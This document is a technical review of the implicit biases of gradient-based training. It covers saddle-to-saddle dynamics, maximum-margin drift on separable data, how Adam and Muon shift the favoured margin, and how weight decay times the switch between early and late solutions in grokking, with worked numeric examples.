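Pesme and Flammarion (2023), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Diagonal Linear Networks*, worked out the exact sequence of solutions for an equivalent form of the diagonal network f(x) = Σ(u_k² − v_k²)x_k trained on the square loss. Their analysis uses the ratio behind this network's L1 preference, p_k, which is the negative loss gradient for w_k accumulated during training, divided by log(1/α²), up to a constant. As α goes to zero, the rules for the final fit also hold throughout training: p_k stays between −1 and 1, and w_k can be positive only if p_k = 1 and negative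 only if p_k = −1.

The network therefore stays at one solution while the p_k of unused features change steadily. When one p_k reaches 1 or −1, the network jumps to the best fit that the rules allow.

A small example shows how a feature can switch off again. The training set has two examples, the input (1, 0.2) with target 0.2 and the input (0, 0.245) with target 0.49, and only the weights (−0.2, 2) fit both. These inputs reproduce the solutions that Pesme and Flammarion list for their own example, although their data matrix contains a −0.2 that should be 0.1. Time is in units of ln(1/α):

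| Weights (w₁, w₂) | Reached at time | Training loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0.07 |
| (0.2, 0) | 10 | 0.06 |
| (0, 1.6) | 13.3 | 0.006 |
| (−0.2, 2) | 46.7 | 0 |

The network starts by using only the first feature, with a positive weight that fits the first example exactly and has no effect on the second. At time 13.3, p₂ also reaches 1. Fitting all the examples exactly requires a negative w₁, but p₁ is still 1, so both weights have to be zero or positive. The best fit under that constraint sets w₁ to zero. The network can move to the exact fit only after p₁ has fallen from 1 to −1, which takes 33 time units.

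The first feature gets a positive weight early because it occurs together with the second in the first example and is the larger of the two, so gradient descent initially attributes some of the second feature's effect to it. Once the second feature is in use, this weight only adds error. At the jump to (0, 1.6), the weights on the first feature shrink almost to zero, so the network removes the old rule instead of outweighing it. A small trace remains, since a switched-off weight has size roughly α^{2(1−|p|)}, and it can regrow quickly if p is still near 1.

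If we score only the sign of the output, the network gets both training examples right from the start, but its output on the input (12, 1) goes from 2.4 to 1.6 and finally to −0.4. The network therefore switches solutions while its training accuracy stays constant, with no penalty on the weights. The remaining training loss drives the switch.

Pesme and Flammarion proved that gradient flow converges to this kind of sequence as α goes to zero, for essentially any regression data. The loss falls at every jump, and the sequence ends at the best fit with the smallest L1 norm. They also proved that if the features are nearly uncorrelated and the true rule uses a few well-separated weights, features switch on roughly in order of the size of their true weights and never switch off. Otherwise features can switch off, even with random data. In a simulation with five random Gaussian examples, seven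 features and a true rule that used two of them, one feature switched on and later off. That run used α = 10⁻¹²⁰, far smaller than any practical initialization. Their theorem gives no bound on how small α must be, and they report that the match with the predicted sequence worsens after each saddle.

Their result also shows that the next jump in the diagonal network depends on gradients accumulated since the start of training, so a feature that has been building up during earlier plateaus can activate before one that would lower the loss faster now. This means that, contrary to a common description, the network doesn't always leave a saddle along the direction of steepest descent.

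### Early alignment in nonlinear networks

Small starting weights affect ReLU networks in a similar way. While all the weights are tiny, so is the output, and the error on each training example almost equals that example's target. Each neuron of a two-layer network then changes almost independently of the others, in a way that increases the correlation between its own output and the targets. During this process, called early alignment, a neuron's direction can settle before its size has grown much, so many neurons come to point the same way and act as one neuron.

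*Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (Kumar and Haupt, 2025) builds on the pair's earlier proof that, in homogeneous networks of any depth, the weights either converge in direction while they remain small or shrink even closer to zero. In the limiting directions that matter for growth, the sizes of a neuron's incoming and outgoing weights are in a fixed proportion, so if one is zero the other must be too. In experiments, many neurons ended up with both sets of weights close to zero, which leaves only a few active neurons when the network escapes the origin. The 2025 paper proves that similar alignment happens near later saddles where some neurons are still unused. The evidence that training then moves to another saddle with more active neurons is experimental.

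Kumar and Haupt used this picture to design a training algorithm, neuron pursuit. It first trains a network with one neuron per layer. In each later round, it adds a neuron with weights chosen according to the theory and trains the enlarged network. The earlier neurons can keep changing, so later solutions need not contain earlier ones.

Bantzis, Simon and Jacot (2025) proved in *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* that, in the direction along which a deep ReLU network escapes the first saddle fastest, the weight matrices of deeper layers are close to rank one. In layer ℓ, the largest singular value exceeds the others by a factor of order ℓ^{1/4}, so the guarantee strengthens only slowly with depth. Early layers can have higher rank. With eight points on a circle and alternating labels, a three-layer network escapes at speed 0.5 if its first layer has rank two, but only at 0.414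 if every layer has rank one. Wider networks found the faster direction more often.

They also trained a six-layer network on the MNIST digits from small weights, and its loss showed two saddles. After the network escaped the first saddle, one singular value dominated every layer, and a second large one appeared towards the end of training. The proof covers only the first escape, and the increase in rank over several saddles remains a conjecture for these networks.

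### Why the early solutions are simple

Simplicity bias is the tendency to learn simple solutions before complex ones. Zhang and colleagues measure simplicity by the number of units a network needs to express a solution, where a unit is a hidden neuron, a convolutional kernel or an attention head. Two facts support this definition. Each point where a narrow network stops training corresponds to points where a wider network also stops, with the extra units unused or duplicating others. And if two units have identical weights, they receive identical gradients and stay identical, so the wide network keeps behaving like a narrower one.

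These facts show that simple solutions can act as stopping points, but not that training visits them. To show that it does, Zhang and colleagues rely on approximations near the saddles in two-layer networks and on simulations. They identify two ways for a plateau to arise. In linear networks, the strongest direction in the data grows fastest in all the units at once. In networks whose output is quadratic in each unit's inner weights, such as attention without the softmax, the unit with the largest starting weights grows fastest. For example, if two units follow dv/dt = v² and start at 0.002 and 0.001, the first reaches 1 at time 499, when the second is only at about 0.002. Adding attention heads narrows the gaps between starting values and shortens the plateaus, while widening a linear network has little effect.

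The pattern does not hold for every network. In a two-layer network with tanh units (smooth units that are nearly linear near zero), the neurons also align along one direction at first. But tanh is not homogeneous, so aligned neurons need not keep acting as a single unit, and the network need not approach a one-unit saddle.

Results for other nonlinear networks are also partial. Abbe, Boix Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023) proved in *SGD Learning on Neural Networks* that two-layer networks learn the relevant input variables in sequence, for a class of target functions on Gaussian data and under technical assumptions about training. *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (2024) proves a simplicity bias without assuming any special structure in the data, but does not explicitly characterise the features the network learns.

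Earlier units can change roles as the number of units increases. Suppose the inputs are Gaussian and the target is max(x₁, 0) + max(x₂, 0). Near the origin, a ReLU neuron grows at a rate set by its correlation with the target, which is 0.66 if it points along either axis and 0.76 if it points halfway between them. Neurons with positive output weights therefore line up halfway. This one-unit solution captures 87% of the target's mean square, but two units can fit the target exactly only if one lies along each axis. At the one-unit saddle, the remaining error pushes any neuron that is slightly off the halfway direction further to the same side. The group can lower the loss by splitting in two, with both halves turning away from the direction they learned first.

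Bantzis and colleagues mention earlier work in which groups of neurons split in this way, and other work in which the groups did not split and training ran into problems. Replacement is therefore possible in nonlinear networks, but the general theorems do not predict when it happens.

### How this differs from starting with large weights

Jacot and colleagues compared the two kinds of start by initializing a deep linear network of width w with weights of variance w^{−γ}. If γ < 1, widening the network moves the starting point closer to an exact fit and further from every saddle. The network is then lazy, and its loss falls without plateaus. If γ > 1, widening the network moves the starting point closer to a saddle, while the nearest exact fit stays at a roughly constant distance. They tested both kinds of start on a 30 × 30 matrix of rank one with 20% of its entries visible. Lazy networks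 learned matrices of almost full rank and predicted the hidden entries no better than predicting zero everywhere. With small starting weights, the test error approached zero.

Both kinds of network can still reverse what they learn early. On the two-example dataset above, a lazy diagonal network increases its first weight to about 0.14 and then lowers it through zero to −0.2. Both networks reverse because the features are correlated, which initially pushes the weights in the wrong direction. The network with small starting weights reverses in jumps, with long plateaus during which one feature's weight is almost zero.

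A network at an intermediate saddle still has substantial training loss, unlike a lazy network that has already fitted its training data. It therefore doesn't need a late bias toward some exact fits over others to leave its current solution. This explains how early solutions disappear while the fit is still improving, but not how one exact fit could replace another.

The route a network takes depends on more than the size of its starting weights. Zhang and colleagues started linear networks from large, low-rank weights with a small random perturbation, and these networks also went through plateaus. They had no plateau at the beginning because they did not start near a saddle, but they already behaved almost like narrower networks. With ordinary random weights of intermediate size, the plateaus were less pronounced, though the networks still learned solutions of roughly increasing complexity.

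## Where does training drift once every example is classified correctly?

Under cross-entropy, a network that already classifies every training example correctly can still lower its loss by making its logits larger. For a linear classifier f(x) = w·x, this never ends. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, give a short proof. Suppose that some weight vector w* classifies every example correctly, which makes the data linearly separable. Multiply each input by its label, +1 or −1, and call the result x_i, so that w is right on example i when w·x_i > 0. The exponential loss Σe^{−w·x_i} has the gradient −Σe^{−w·x_i}x_i, and the inner product of this gradient with w* is

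−Σ_i e^{−w·x_i}(w*·x_i).

Every factor in the sum is positive, so the result is negative and the gradient cannot be zero at any finite w. The loss can get arbitrarily close to zero but has no minimum, and gradient descent with small enough steps makes w grow without bound. The same argument works for the logistic loss.

### The logarithmic clock

The margin grows very slowly. With a single weight w and the loss e^{−w}, gradient flow gives dw/dt = e^{−w}, so a weight that starts at zero follows w = ln(1 + t). The margin is w, and the loss is 1/(1 + t). Reaching a margin of 10 takes about 22,000 time units. Going from 10 to 20 takes about 22,000 times as long, because the gradient has the same size as the loss and shrinks as the margin grows.

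With several examples, each one contributes to the gradient in proportion to e^{−margin}, so the examples with the smallest margins come to dominate. Suppose the training set consists of 100 copies of the input (1, 0) and one copy of (0, 1), all with the label +1. A linear classifier that starts at zero and follows gradient flow on the summed exponential loss has the weights

w₁ = ln(1 + 100t), w₂ = ln(1 + t).

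Both weights are positive as soon as training begins, so the classifier gets every training example right. At first w₁ grows 100 times as fast as w₂. Later w₁ − w₂ approaches ln 100 ≈ 4.6 while both weights keep growing. The direction of w therefore approaches (1, 1), which has the largest margin for a given L2 norm.

| Time | w₂/w₁ | Cosine with (1, 1) | Normalized margin | Training loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
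| just after 0 | 0.01 | 0.71 | 0.01 | 101 |
| 98 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.02 |
| 10⁶ | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.60 | 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 10¹⁸ | 0.90 | 0.999 | 0.67 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁸ |
| limit | 1 | 1 | 0.71 | 0 |

The classifier has fixed features and no weight penalty. Its prediction changes on the input (−1, 2) at time 98, on (−3, 4) at about 10⁶ and on (−9, 10) at about 10¹⁸.

### The theorem for linear classifiers

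Soudry and colleagues proved that every linearly separable dataset leads to the same pattern, from any starting weights, if the step size is small enough and the loss has an exponential tail, as the logistic loss does:

w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t).

Here ŵ is the shortest vector that gives every example a margin of at least 1, and it points in the direction with the largest L2 margin. The remainder ρ(t) stays bounded for almost all datasets and otherwise grows no faster than log log t. In the example above, ŵ = (1, 1) and ρ approaches (4.6, 0).

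This happens because the examples with the smallest margins eventually supply almost all of the gradient. As a result, w becomes a sum of those examples with non-negative coefficients, plus a remainder that becomes negligible relative to w, and this form is the condition that identifies the maximum-margin solution. The starting weights affect only ρ, so their influence on the direction of w fades, unlike in linear regression with the square loss.

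The direction w(t)/‖w(t)‖ approaches its limit at a rate of 1/log t, while the loss shrinks like 1/t. The loss must therefore become exponentially small before the direction is close to its limit.

*Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Nacson, Lee and colleagues, 2018) shows that no better rate is possible with a fixed step size. For linear models with the exponential loss, larger steps that make up for the vanishing gradients improve the rate to log t/√t. The paper also shows that losses with heavier tails do not lead to the L2 maximum margin. For example, if the loss falls like 1/m as the margin m grows, an example with twice the smallest margin always contributes a quarter as much to the gradient as an example at the smallest margin, so it never stops influencing the direction.

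### From linear classifiers to networks

Lyu and Li's theorem, that a smoothed normalized margin keeps rising after a homogeneous network fits its data, extends this result. For the exponential loss, the smoothed margin is

log(1/loss)/‖θ‖^L.

With N training examples, the smoothed normalized margin is below the true normalized margin by at most log N/‖θ‖^L, and this gap vanishes as the weights grow. The theorem applies once the summed loss is small enough to guarantee that every example is classified correctly. For the logistic loss the threshold is ln 2, since a single misclassified example adds at least that much to the loss.

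To prove it, Lyu and Li split the movement of the weights into a part that lengthens θ and a part that turns it. Write θ̂ = θ/‖θ‖ for the direction and γ̃ for the smoothed margin. Then

d log γ̃/d log‖θ‖ ≥ L·‖dθ̂/d log‖θ‖‖².

The right side is positive whenever the direction is changing, so any change in direction raises the smoothed margin. Once gradient flow has brought a homogeneous network below the loss threshold, the network can therefore switch only to a solution with a larger smoothed margin.

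Depth has little effect on how fast the logits grow. Lyu and Li showed that the norm of the weights in a network of depth L grows like (log t)^{1/L}. Since the logits scale as ‖θ‖^L, they grow like log t at any depth.

The theorem does not establish whether the direction converges, and Lyu and Li constructed a smooth homogeneous function on which it circles forever. In *Directional convergence and alignment in deep learning*, Ji and Telgarsky (2020) proved that it does converge for a broad class of homogeneous models that includes ReLU networks without bias terms. They also showed that in a deep linear network with one output, every weight matrix approaches rank one and aligns with the matrices of the neighbouring layers. Small starting weights give a deep linear network a similar structure near its first saddle, long before it fits the data.

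### A limit that need not be the best

For a linear classifier, gradient descent converges to the direction with the largest margin. For a network, Lyu and Li proved only that the limit direction satisfies the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions for the problem of minimising ½‖θ‖² while every example has a margin of at least 1. These conditions require θ to be a sum of the gradients y_i∇f(x_i) with non-negative coefficients, which can be above zero only for examples with a margin of exactly 1. At such a point, no small change of direction raises the margin to first order, but a very different direction may have a much larger margin.

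This can happen in a three-layer relative of the diagonal network, f(x) = u₁³x₁ + u₂³x₂, trained on the single example (2, 1) with label +1. If the weight vector has length 1, the direction (1, 0) gives a margin of 2 and (0, 1) gives a margin of 1. Both directions satisfy the KKT conditions, and (0, 1) is even a local maximum, since turning it slightly toward (1, 0) lowers the margin.

Under gradient flow on the exponential loss,

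1/u_k = 1/u_k(0) − 3x_k s,

where s is the loss accumulated over training. The weight whose right side reaches zero first grows without limit, and the other stops at a finite size. If the weights start at (0.1, 0.3), u₂ diverges as s approaches 1.11, when u₁ has only reached 0.3. The normalized margin rises from 0.92 to 1, in agreement with Lyu and Li's theorem, but never gets near 2. The network's answer on the test input (−1, 3) does not change.

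A two-layer version, f(x) = u₁²x₁ + u₂²x₂, does switch solutions from the same starting weights. Each weight grows in proportion to its size, at a rate set by x_k, so u₁ always overtakes u₂. In the three-layer network, that rate also increases with the weight's size, which can make an early lead permanent.

Lyu and Li also describe the limit in terms of the neural tangent kernel (NTK). A smooth homogeneous network converges to a maximum-margin classifier whose kernel is the NTK at the limiting weights, whereas a lazy network uses the NTK at initialization.

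### Which margin the optimizer favours

The margin is measured relative to the size of the weights, so the direction with the largest margin depends on which norm is used. For a linear classifier and the single example (2, 1), that direction is (2, 1) under the L2 norm and (1, 0) under the L1 norm, as before. Under the L∞ norm, which is the largest absolute weight, it is (1, 1).

Gradient descent favours parameters with a small L2 norm, which may correspond to a different norm of the function. In the diagonal network f(x) = Σ(u_k² − v_k²)x_k, the effective weight is w_k = u_k² − v_k², and the parameters that produce it with the smallest L2 norm have one of u_k², v_k² equal to |w_k| and the other equal to zero. Their squared L2 norm is then Σ|w_k|, the L1 norm of w, so the network drifts toward the L1 maximum margin solution.

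Other optimizers favour other norms. Soudry and colleagues trained a linear classifier with Adam for two million epochs and found that it did not reach the L2 maximum margin, whereas gradient descent with or without momentum approached it. Gronich and Vardi (2026), in *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks*, extended the comparison to nonlinear networks. They treat an optimizer as a form of steepest descent, which takes the step that lowers the loss fastest among all steps of a given length, where each optimizer measures length in its own way. Three results follow, each a convergence to KKT points:

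- Gradient descent with momentum favours the L2 margin.
- Adam favours the L∞ margin, because late in training its steps resemble those of sign gradient descent, which moves every weight by the same amount.
- Muon, an optimizer that gives all the singular values of each matrix update the same size, favours the margin relative to the largest singular value of any weight matrix.

The proofs assume that the weights' direction converges, that the learning rate decays quickly, and that the network is smooth, which excludes ordinary ReLU units. Gronich and Vardi trained two-layer networks to classify 2,048 MNIST digits as even or odd until the loss reached 10⁻⁸. Normalized gradient descent reached the largest L2 margin, Muon the largest margin in its own norm, and Adam and a sign-based method the largest L∞ margins. This held for both ReLU and squared-ReLU units.

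Whether the learned solution switches can depend on the optimizer. When the two-feature diagonal network starts from equal weights, gradient descent eventually changes its classification of the input (−1, 3). Adam's step for a weight does not depend on the scale of that weight's gradients, ignoring the small constant that prevents division by zero. Here the gradients for the two features always differ by a factor of two, so Adam keeps w₁ = w₂ and the classification never changes.

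### Adam's bias depends on the learning rate schedule

A quickly decaying learning rate is unusual in practice, and *Watch Your Step* (Gronich and Vardi, 2026) shows that Adam behaves differently without one. Adam divides each weight's step by the square root of a running average of that weight's squared gradients. Each update multiplies the old average by β₂, usually 0.999, before adding the new squared gradient's contribution. As long as the average reflects the current size of the gradients, every weight moves at a similar speed, as in sign gradient descent.

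After a classifier fits its data, its gradients can shrink slightly faster than Adam's running average of squared gradients decays. The average then consists mostly of old gradients, and its proportions across the weights stop changing. From then on, Adam acts like gradient descent with momentum and a fixed multiplier on each weight's step, set by gradients from earlier in training.

For a homogeneous network of degree L and a learning rate proportional to 1/t^a, the outcome depends on a:

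| Learning rate decay | Margin that Adam favours |
| --- | --- |
| a > 1 − 1/L | L∞ |
| a from ½ − 1/L to 1 − 1/L | L∞, if the gradient's direction settles and no weight's share of it vanishes |
| a < ½ − 1/L | a weighted L2 margin that differs from run to run |

A constant learning rate falls in the last row for any network with L > 2. Gronich and Vardi proved that no single norm describes Adam's implicit bias in this range. On a fixed dataset of two examples, they could continuously vary the final direction of a small deep linear network by changing only its initial weights. Under these conditions, early training can permanently affect the late solution.

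The unnormalized margin also stops growing logarithmically when a < 1 − 1/L. It grows in proportion to t instead, so going from 10 to 20 takes about as long as reaching 10. The loss falls like β₂^{t/2}, almost independently of the learning rate. With β₂ = 0.999, it shrinks tenfold about every 4,600 steps.

Gronich and Vardi tested these predictions on three-layer ReLU networks trained on 1,024 MNIST digits down to a loss of 10⁻²⁰. As the theory predicts, the L∞ margin was largest for a learning rate proportional to 1/t^{0.7} and smallest for schedules close to constant. The theory leaves out the small constant that protects Adam from division by zero. PyTorch sets this constant to 10⁻⁸, and once the gradients are much smaller than that, Adam turns into ordinary gradient descent with momentum and should favour the L2 margin. Runs with the constant had similar margins to runs without it for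 most of training, but late in those whose learning rate decayed at least as fast as 1/t^{0.5}, the L2 margin rose and the L∞ margin fell.

### How much of the drift a real run completes

The theorems describe what happens as training time goes to infinity, but real runs stop long before the direction has converged. *Non-asymptotic implicit bias of logistic regression at early-stage gradient descent dynamics* (Bao, 2026) studies the early stage for linear classifiers. If every input has length at most 1 and the best possible margin is γ, the cosine between the weight vector w and the maximum-margin direction rises to about γ during this stage. It can reach about √γ for datasets whose mean lies close to the maximum-margin direction. For γ = 0.1, these values are 0.1 and 0.32. The result doesn't cover closer alignment, which may come only through the slow 1/log t convergence.

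In Bao's simulations, the direction of w settles well before its length stops growing noticeably, and it ends up closer to the maximum-margin direction than the theorem guarantees. The time bound is much too loose to predict how long a run takes. With γ = 0.5, it allows more than e²⁰⁰⁰ time units for the cosine to rise from 0 to 0.5. The analysis also requires small step sizes, and larger ones may speed up the alignment.

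In the example with 101 inputs, the cosine rose from 0.71 to 0.95 in 98 time units, but the remaining improvement took more than 10¹⁸ time units. A model trained for an ordinary length of time would therefore change its prediction on (−1, 2) but not on (−9, 10). If the late solution differs from the early one only in the last few degrees of rotation, a practical run may never reach the switch, even though the theorem guarantees it in the limit.

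Measurements on networks also show a slow drift. Lyu and Li trained convolutional networks on MNIST with minibatch gradient descent at a constant learning rate of 0.01. The normalized margin kept rising after the networks had fitted the data, but reached only about 1.8 × 10⁻⁴ after 10,000 epochs. When they raised the learning rate as the loss fell, the margin after 10,000 epochs was nearly seven times as large, about 1.2 × 10⁻³. The loss in that run was below 10⁻⁸⁰⁰ by then, which 64-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. The margin also grew in networks with bias terms, which are not homogeneous and so lie outside the theorem.

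Soudry and colleagues trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with momentum and no regularizer for 4,000 epochs. They recorded the weight norm of the last layer and not the margin:

| Epoch | Weight norm | Training loss | Training error | Validation loss | Validation error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 400 | 20.3 | 0.002 | 0.07% | 0.77 | 9.1% |
| 2,000 | 25.9 | 10⁻⁴ | 0% | 1.01 | 8.92% |
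| 4,000 | 27.5 | 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 0% | 1.18 | 8.9% |

The validation loss rose by half while the validation error fell slightly. The theorem predicts this combination for linear classifiers, because growing weights make the classifier more confident in every remaining mistake. A rising test loss therefore does not show that a network's rule is getting worse. The error fell by only 0.2 percentage points over the last 3,600 epochs, so any drift in this network changed few of its predictions on ordinary test images.

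## When do the early and late preferences point to different solutions, and how long does the switch take?

A drift toward larger margins changes a network's answers only if the early and late solutions disagree on some inputs and training lasts long enough to get from one to the other. Lyu and colleagues proved results on both points for homogeneous networks trained from large initial weights with small weight decay. In their setting, weight decay ends the early solution, so the theorems do not describe a switch caused by implicit bias alone. The theorems give a formula for the switching time, which we can compare with the time a network needs to switch without weight decay.

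### How weight decay ends the lazy phase

The starting weights are αθ̄, where θ̄ is a fixed vector at which the network's output is zero for every input, and α is large. Training follows gradient flow on the loss plus (λ/2)‖θ‖², and λ shrinks like a power of 1/α. The penalty pulls every weight toward zero at rate λ. The loss also moves the weights, but a network with large weights needs only a tiny change of direction to fit its data. For a long time, therefore,

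θ(t) ≈ αe^{−λt} θ̄.

The weights can lose almost all of their norm while their direction barely changes, whereas in ordinary lazy training they stay close to where they started. At time t, the network is about as lazy as one initialized at the smaller weights αe^{−λt}θ̄.

To see when this ends, write δ for the change in direction, so that θ = αe^{−λt}(θ̄ + δ). For a homogeneous network of degree L, the output is then

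f(θ; x) ≈ (αe^{−λt})^L ∇f(θ̄; x)·δ.

To produce a logit of a given size, δ has to be proportional to (αe^{−λt})^{−L}. This is negligible as long as αe^{−λt} is large. It reaches ordinary size when αe^{−λt} is about 1, which happens at

t ≈ (1/λ) log α.

With λ = 0.001 and α = 100, this is about 4,600 time units, where one unit corresponds to 1/η steps of gradient descent with step size η. Lyu and colleagues proved that, as α grows, the network has the early solution at any fixed fraction of this time, and that it comes close to the late one at some point soon afterwards:

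| Loss | Early solution | Late solution |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exponential | largest L2 margin on the initial features | a KKT point of the largest-margin problem for the whole network |
| Square | exact fit with the smallest norm on the initial features | a KKT point of the smallest-norm problem for the whole network |

A KKT point need not be the best solution, as in Lyu and Li's theorem on margins. The proofs also assume a smooth network, which excludes ReLU units.

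According to earlier explanations of grokking, networks generalise when the norm of their weights falls within a certain range, and weight decay takes time to bring it there. Lyu and colleagues object that a homogeneous network can represent the same classifiers at every norm, so the norm alone cannot explain a change in test accuracy. In their account, the norm matters because it determines how much the weights must change direction to fit the data.

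Their two-layer ReLU network for modular addition behaved as the formula predicts, although the theorem does not cover it. Multiplying the starting weights by up to 100 or reducing the weight decay delayed the jump in test accuracy. Too much weight decay eventually made even the training accuracy collapse.

### The switch in the two-feature network

The switch is easy to follow in the diagonal network f(x) = Σ(u_k² − v_k²)x_k. As in training without a penalty, the network should move from the solution with the largest L2 margin toward the one with the largest L1 margin. Lyu and colleagues expect it to reach the L1 solution, but they proved only that it comes close to a KKT point.

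Take again the single input (2, 1) with label +1 and the exponential loss. Weight decay changes the earlier formulas only by replacing α with αe^{−λt}:

w₁ = 2α²e^{−2λt} sinh(2s), w₂ = 2α²e^{−2λt} sinh(s).

The loss keeps the logit from falling much below 8, so s has to grow as the factor in front shrinks. The ratio w₂/w₁ = 1/(2 cosh s) then falls. With α = 100 and λ = 0.001, it changes as follows:

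| Time | w₂/w₁ |
| --- | --- |
| 100 | 0.50 |
| 4,000 | 0.48 |
| 4,600 | 0.41 |
| 5,000 | 0.31 |
| 6,000 | 0.12 |
| 8,000 | 0.02 |

The prediction on the test input (−1, 3) flips at about 4,900. The turn from one direction to the other takes a few multiples of 1/λ for any α, but the wait before it grows with log α. In the theorem, a "sharp" switch means that the turn is short compared with the wait when α is large enough. At α = 100 the wait is only 4.6 times 1/λ, so the turn is still fairly gradual.

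### Data on which the late solution is better or worse

Lyu and colleagues trained diagonal networks on two classification problems that differ in which margin suits the data. Late in training, test accuracy rose to 100% on the first problem and fell to nearly 50% on the second. In the first, each input was a random list of 100,000 values of +1 or −1, and the label depended on three of them. Training used 256 examples, a weight decay of 0.001 and starting weights with a total norm of 128.

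If the label depends on k of d features, the solution with the largest L2 margin needs on the order of kd examples to generalise, which is 300,000 here. The solution with the largest L1 margin needs on the order of k² log d, or about 100. The 256 examples in the experiment fall between the two. But these estimates ignore constants, and the bound that Lyu and colleagues prove for the L1 solution allows a test error above 100% at this sample size. The experiment therefore gives better evidence than the bound does that 256 examples are enough.

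The formula (1/λ) log α gives no usable prediction for this run. A norm of 128 spread evenly over 200,000 weights makes each weight about 0.29, and the logarithm of 0.29 is negative. The network can still be lazy because its output adds up 100,000 features, so each weight needs to change only slightly to fit the data. This problem doesn't arise in the theorem, where the network and the data stay fixed while α grows.

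The second problem used 32 examples. Lyu and colleagues made each one by drawing a Gaussian vector and moving it 12.5 units away from a dividing plane, which left a gap 25 units wide between the classes. The label was the side of the plane the vector lay on. This experiment also used large starting weights and a small weight decay. Test accuracy dropped late in training, which they called misgrokking.

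Comparing the two margins explains the drop. With 100,000 features, as in the first problem, the direction w* that separates the classes is a random unit vector spread over all the features. Its L1 norm is about 250, so its L1 margin is only about 12.5/250 = 0.05. Among so many features, some match most of the 32 labels by chance. A combination of a few dozen of these has an L1 margin roughly ten times as large, but predicts new labels only slightly better than random guessing. The L2 solution is close to an average of the training examples, each multiplied by its label. In that average, the shifts along w* add up and most of the random variation cancels.

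For regression, Lyu and colleagues used matrix completion, where a network fills in the missing entries of a table. They wrote the table as UUᵀ − VVᵀ and started both matrices at α times the identity. At that starting point each entry depends on its own parameters, so fitting one entry gives no information about the others. The early solution therefore fits the visible entries and fills in zero everywhere else. If training finds the best KKT point, the late solution has the smallest nuclear norm (the sum of the singular values), which favours low-rank tables.

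They tested this on a 97 × 97 multiplication table, which has rank one, with 5% of the entries visible, α = 10, a weight decay of 10⁻⁴ and a learning rate of 0.1. Gradient descent fitted the visible entries in about 10 steps, but the test loss fell sharply after about a million. The formula gives 230,000 steps, about a quarter of the observed number.

### What happens between the two solutions

These theorems describe the network just before and just after the switch. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir, 2025) describes the path the weights take in between. The result covers any sufficiently smooth loss for which gradient flow without a penalty stays bounded, and it doesn't require large starting weights or a homogeneous network. Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir assume that the solutions near the one the network first reaches form a smooth surface in weight space.

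As the weight decay strength λ goes to zero, training splits into two phases. In the first, the network follows almost the same path as it would without weight decay and reaches an exact fit. The second takes time of order 1/λ. Weight decay pulls the weights toward zero, but the loss gradient counteracts the part of this pull that points off the surface of exact fits. The remaining part moves the network along the surface and reduces its norm. This motion is a Riemannian gradient flow, meaning gradient flow confined to a curved surface.

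The training dynamics of linear regression can be solved exactly, and the solution shows both phases. The parts of the weight vector that the data determine settle in a time that hardly depends on λ. The parts that do not affect the training outputs shrink in proportion to e^{−λt}. The model therefore moves from the exact fit closest to its starting point, where gradient flow alone would stop, to the exact fit with the smallest L2 norm.

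The diagonal network moves in a similar way from one exact fit to another. Weight decay replaces α with αe^{−λt}, so the network at time t is almost the exact fit it would have reached without a penalty if it had started at that smaller scale. In the regression example with input (2, 1) and target 2, a network that starts at α = 1 first fits the data with weights of about (0.80, 0.39). With λ = 0.001, its scale falls to 0.01 after 4,600 time units, and the weights are then about (0.995, 0.010). Along the way it passes through all the Q solutions between the L2 and L1 preferences.

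Boursier and colleagues found the same pattern in experiments, all with weight decay. In one, they trained a network to fill in a 20 × 20 matrix of rank three from half of its entries, with λ = 0.001. The network fitted the visible entries by time 1, with many large singular values. All but three began to shrink at around time 100, and by time 10,000 the network had recovered the true matrix. A two-layer ReLU network with 100 neurons, trained on 10 points, also fitted its data by time 1, and by time 100,000 it had found a solution with a smaller norm and a much lower test loss. The theory does not cover ReLU networks because they are not smooth.

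In diagonal networks and matrix completion, the surface of solutions can stop being smooth where weights or singular values reach zero, which is where sparse and low-rank solutions lie. Boursier and colleagues can therefore describe the drift toward these solutions but cannot prove that the network reaches them. They also make no claim about test error, since a smaller norm helps only if it suits the data.

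The theory also leaves out classification of separable data, because an unpenalised network's weights grow forever on such data. In the cases it covers, the second phase comes entirely from weight decay, since gradient flow without it stays at the first exact fit it reaches.

### The switching time without a penalty

In Lyu and colleagues' modular addition runs with cross-entropy loss, the switch took much longer without weight decay. With weight decay, test accuracy jumped after about 20,000 time units (10⁷ steps at a learning rate of 0.002). Without it, test accuracy rose from near zero to 100% as time went from 10^(10²) to 10^(10⁴).

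To reach such long times, they made the learning rate inversely proportional to the loss, added up the learning rates to get the equivalent time, and plotted accuracy against the logarithm of the logarithm of time. The steps were still small enough to stay close to gradient flow, so instability probably didn't cause the improvement. At the original learning rate, test accuracy would have started to rise only after more than 10¹⁰² steps.

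On the logarithmic clock, the loss is roughly one over the elapsed time, so it was around 10⁻¹⁰⁰ when test accuracy began to rise and around 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ when accuracy reached 100%. Between these points, the smallest margin had to grow about a hundredfold, from roughly 230 to 23,000.

The two-feature network shows why the two kinds of run take such different times. The prediction on (−1, 3) flips when the logit on the training example reaches 7√5 times the square of the current scale. Without a penalty the scale stays at α, so the logit has to climb to 7√5·α² while growing only like log t. With weight decay the logit can stay where it is, because the scale falls exponentially until the condition holds. The flip then happens at these times:

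| Starting scale α | With λ = 0.001 | With no penalty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 300 | 50,000 |
| 3 | 1,400 | 10⁵⁸ |
| 10 | 2,600 | 10⁶⁷⁶ |
| 100 | 4,900 | about 10⁶⁸⁰⁰⁰ |

With weight decay, multiplying α by ten delays the switch by 2,300 time units. Without weight decay, the time to switch grows roughly exponentially in α². If training without weight decay ends at a loss of 10⁻⁸, the switch happens only when α is below about 1.1.

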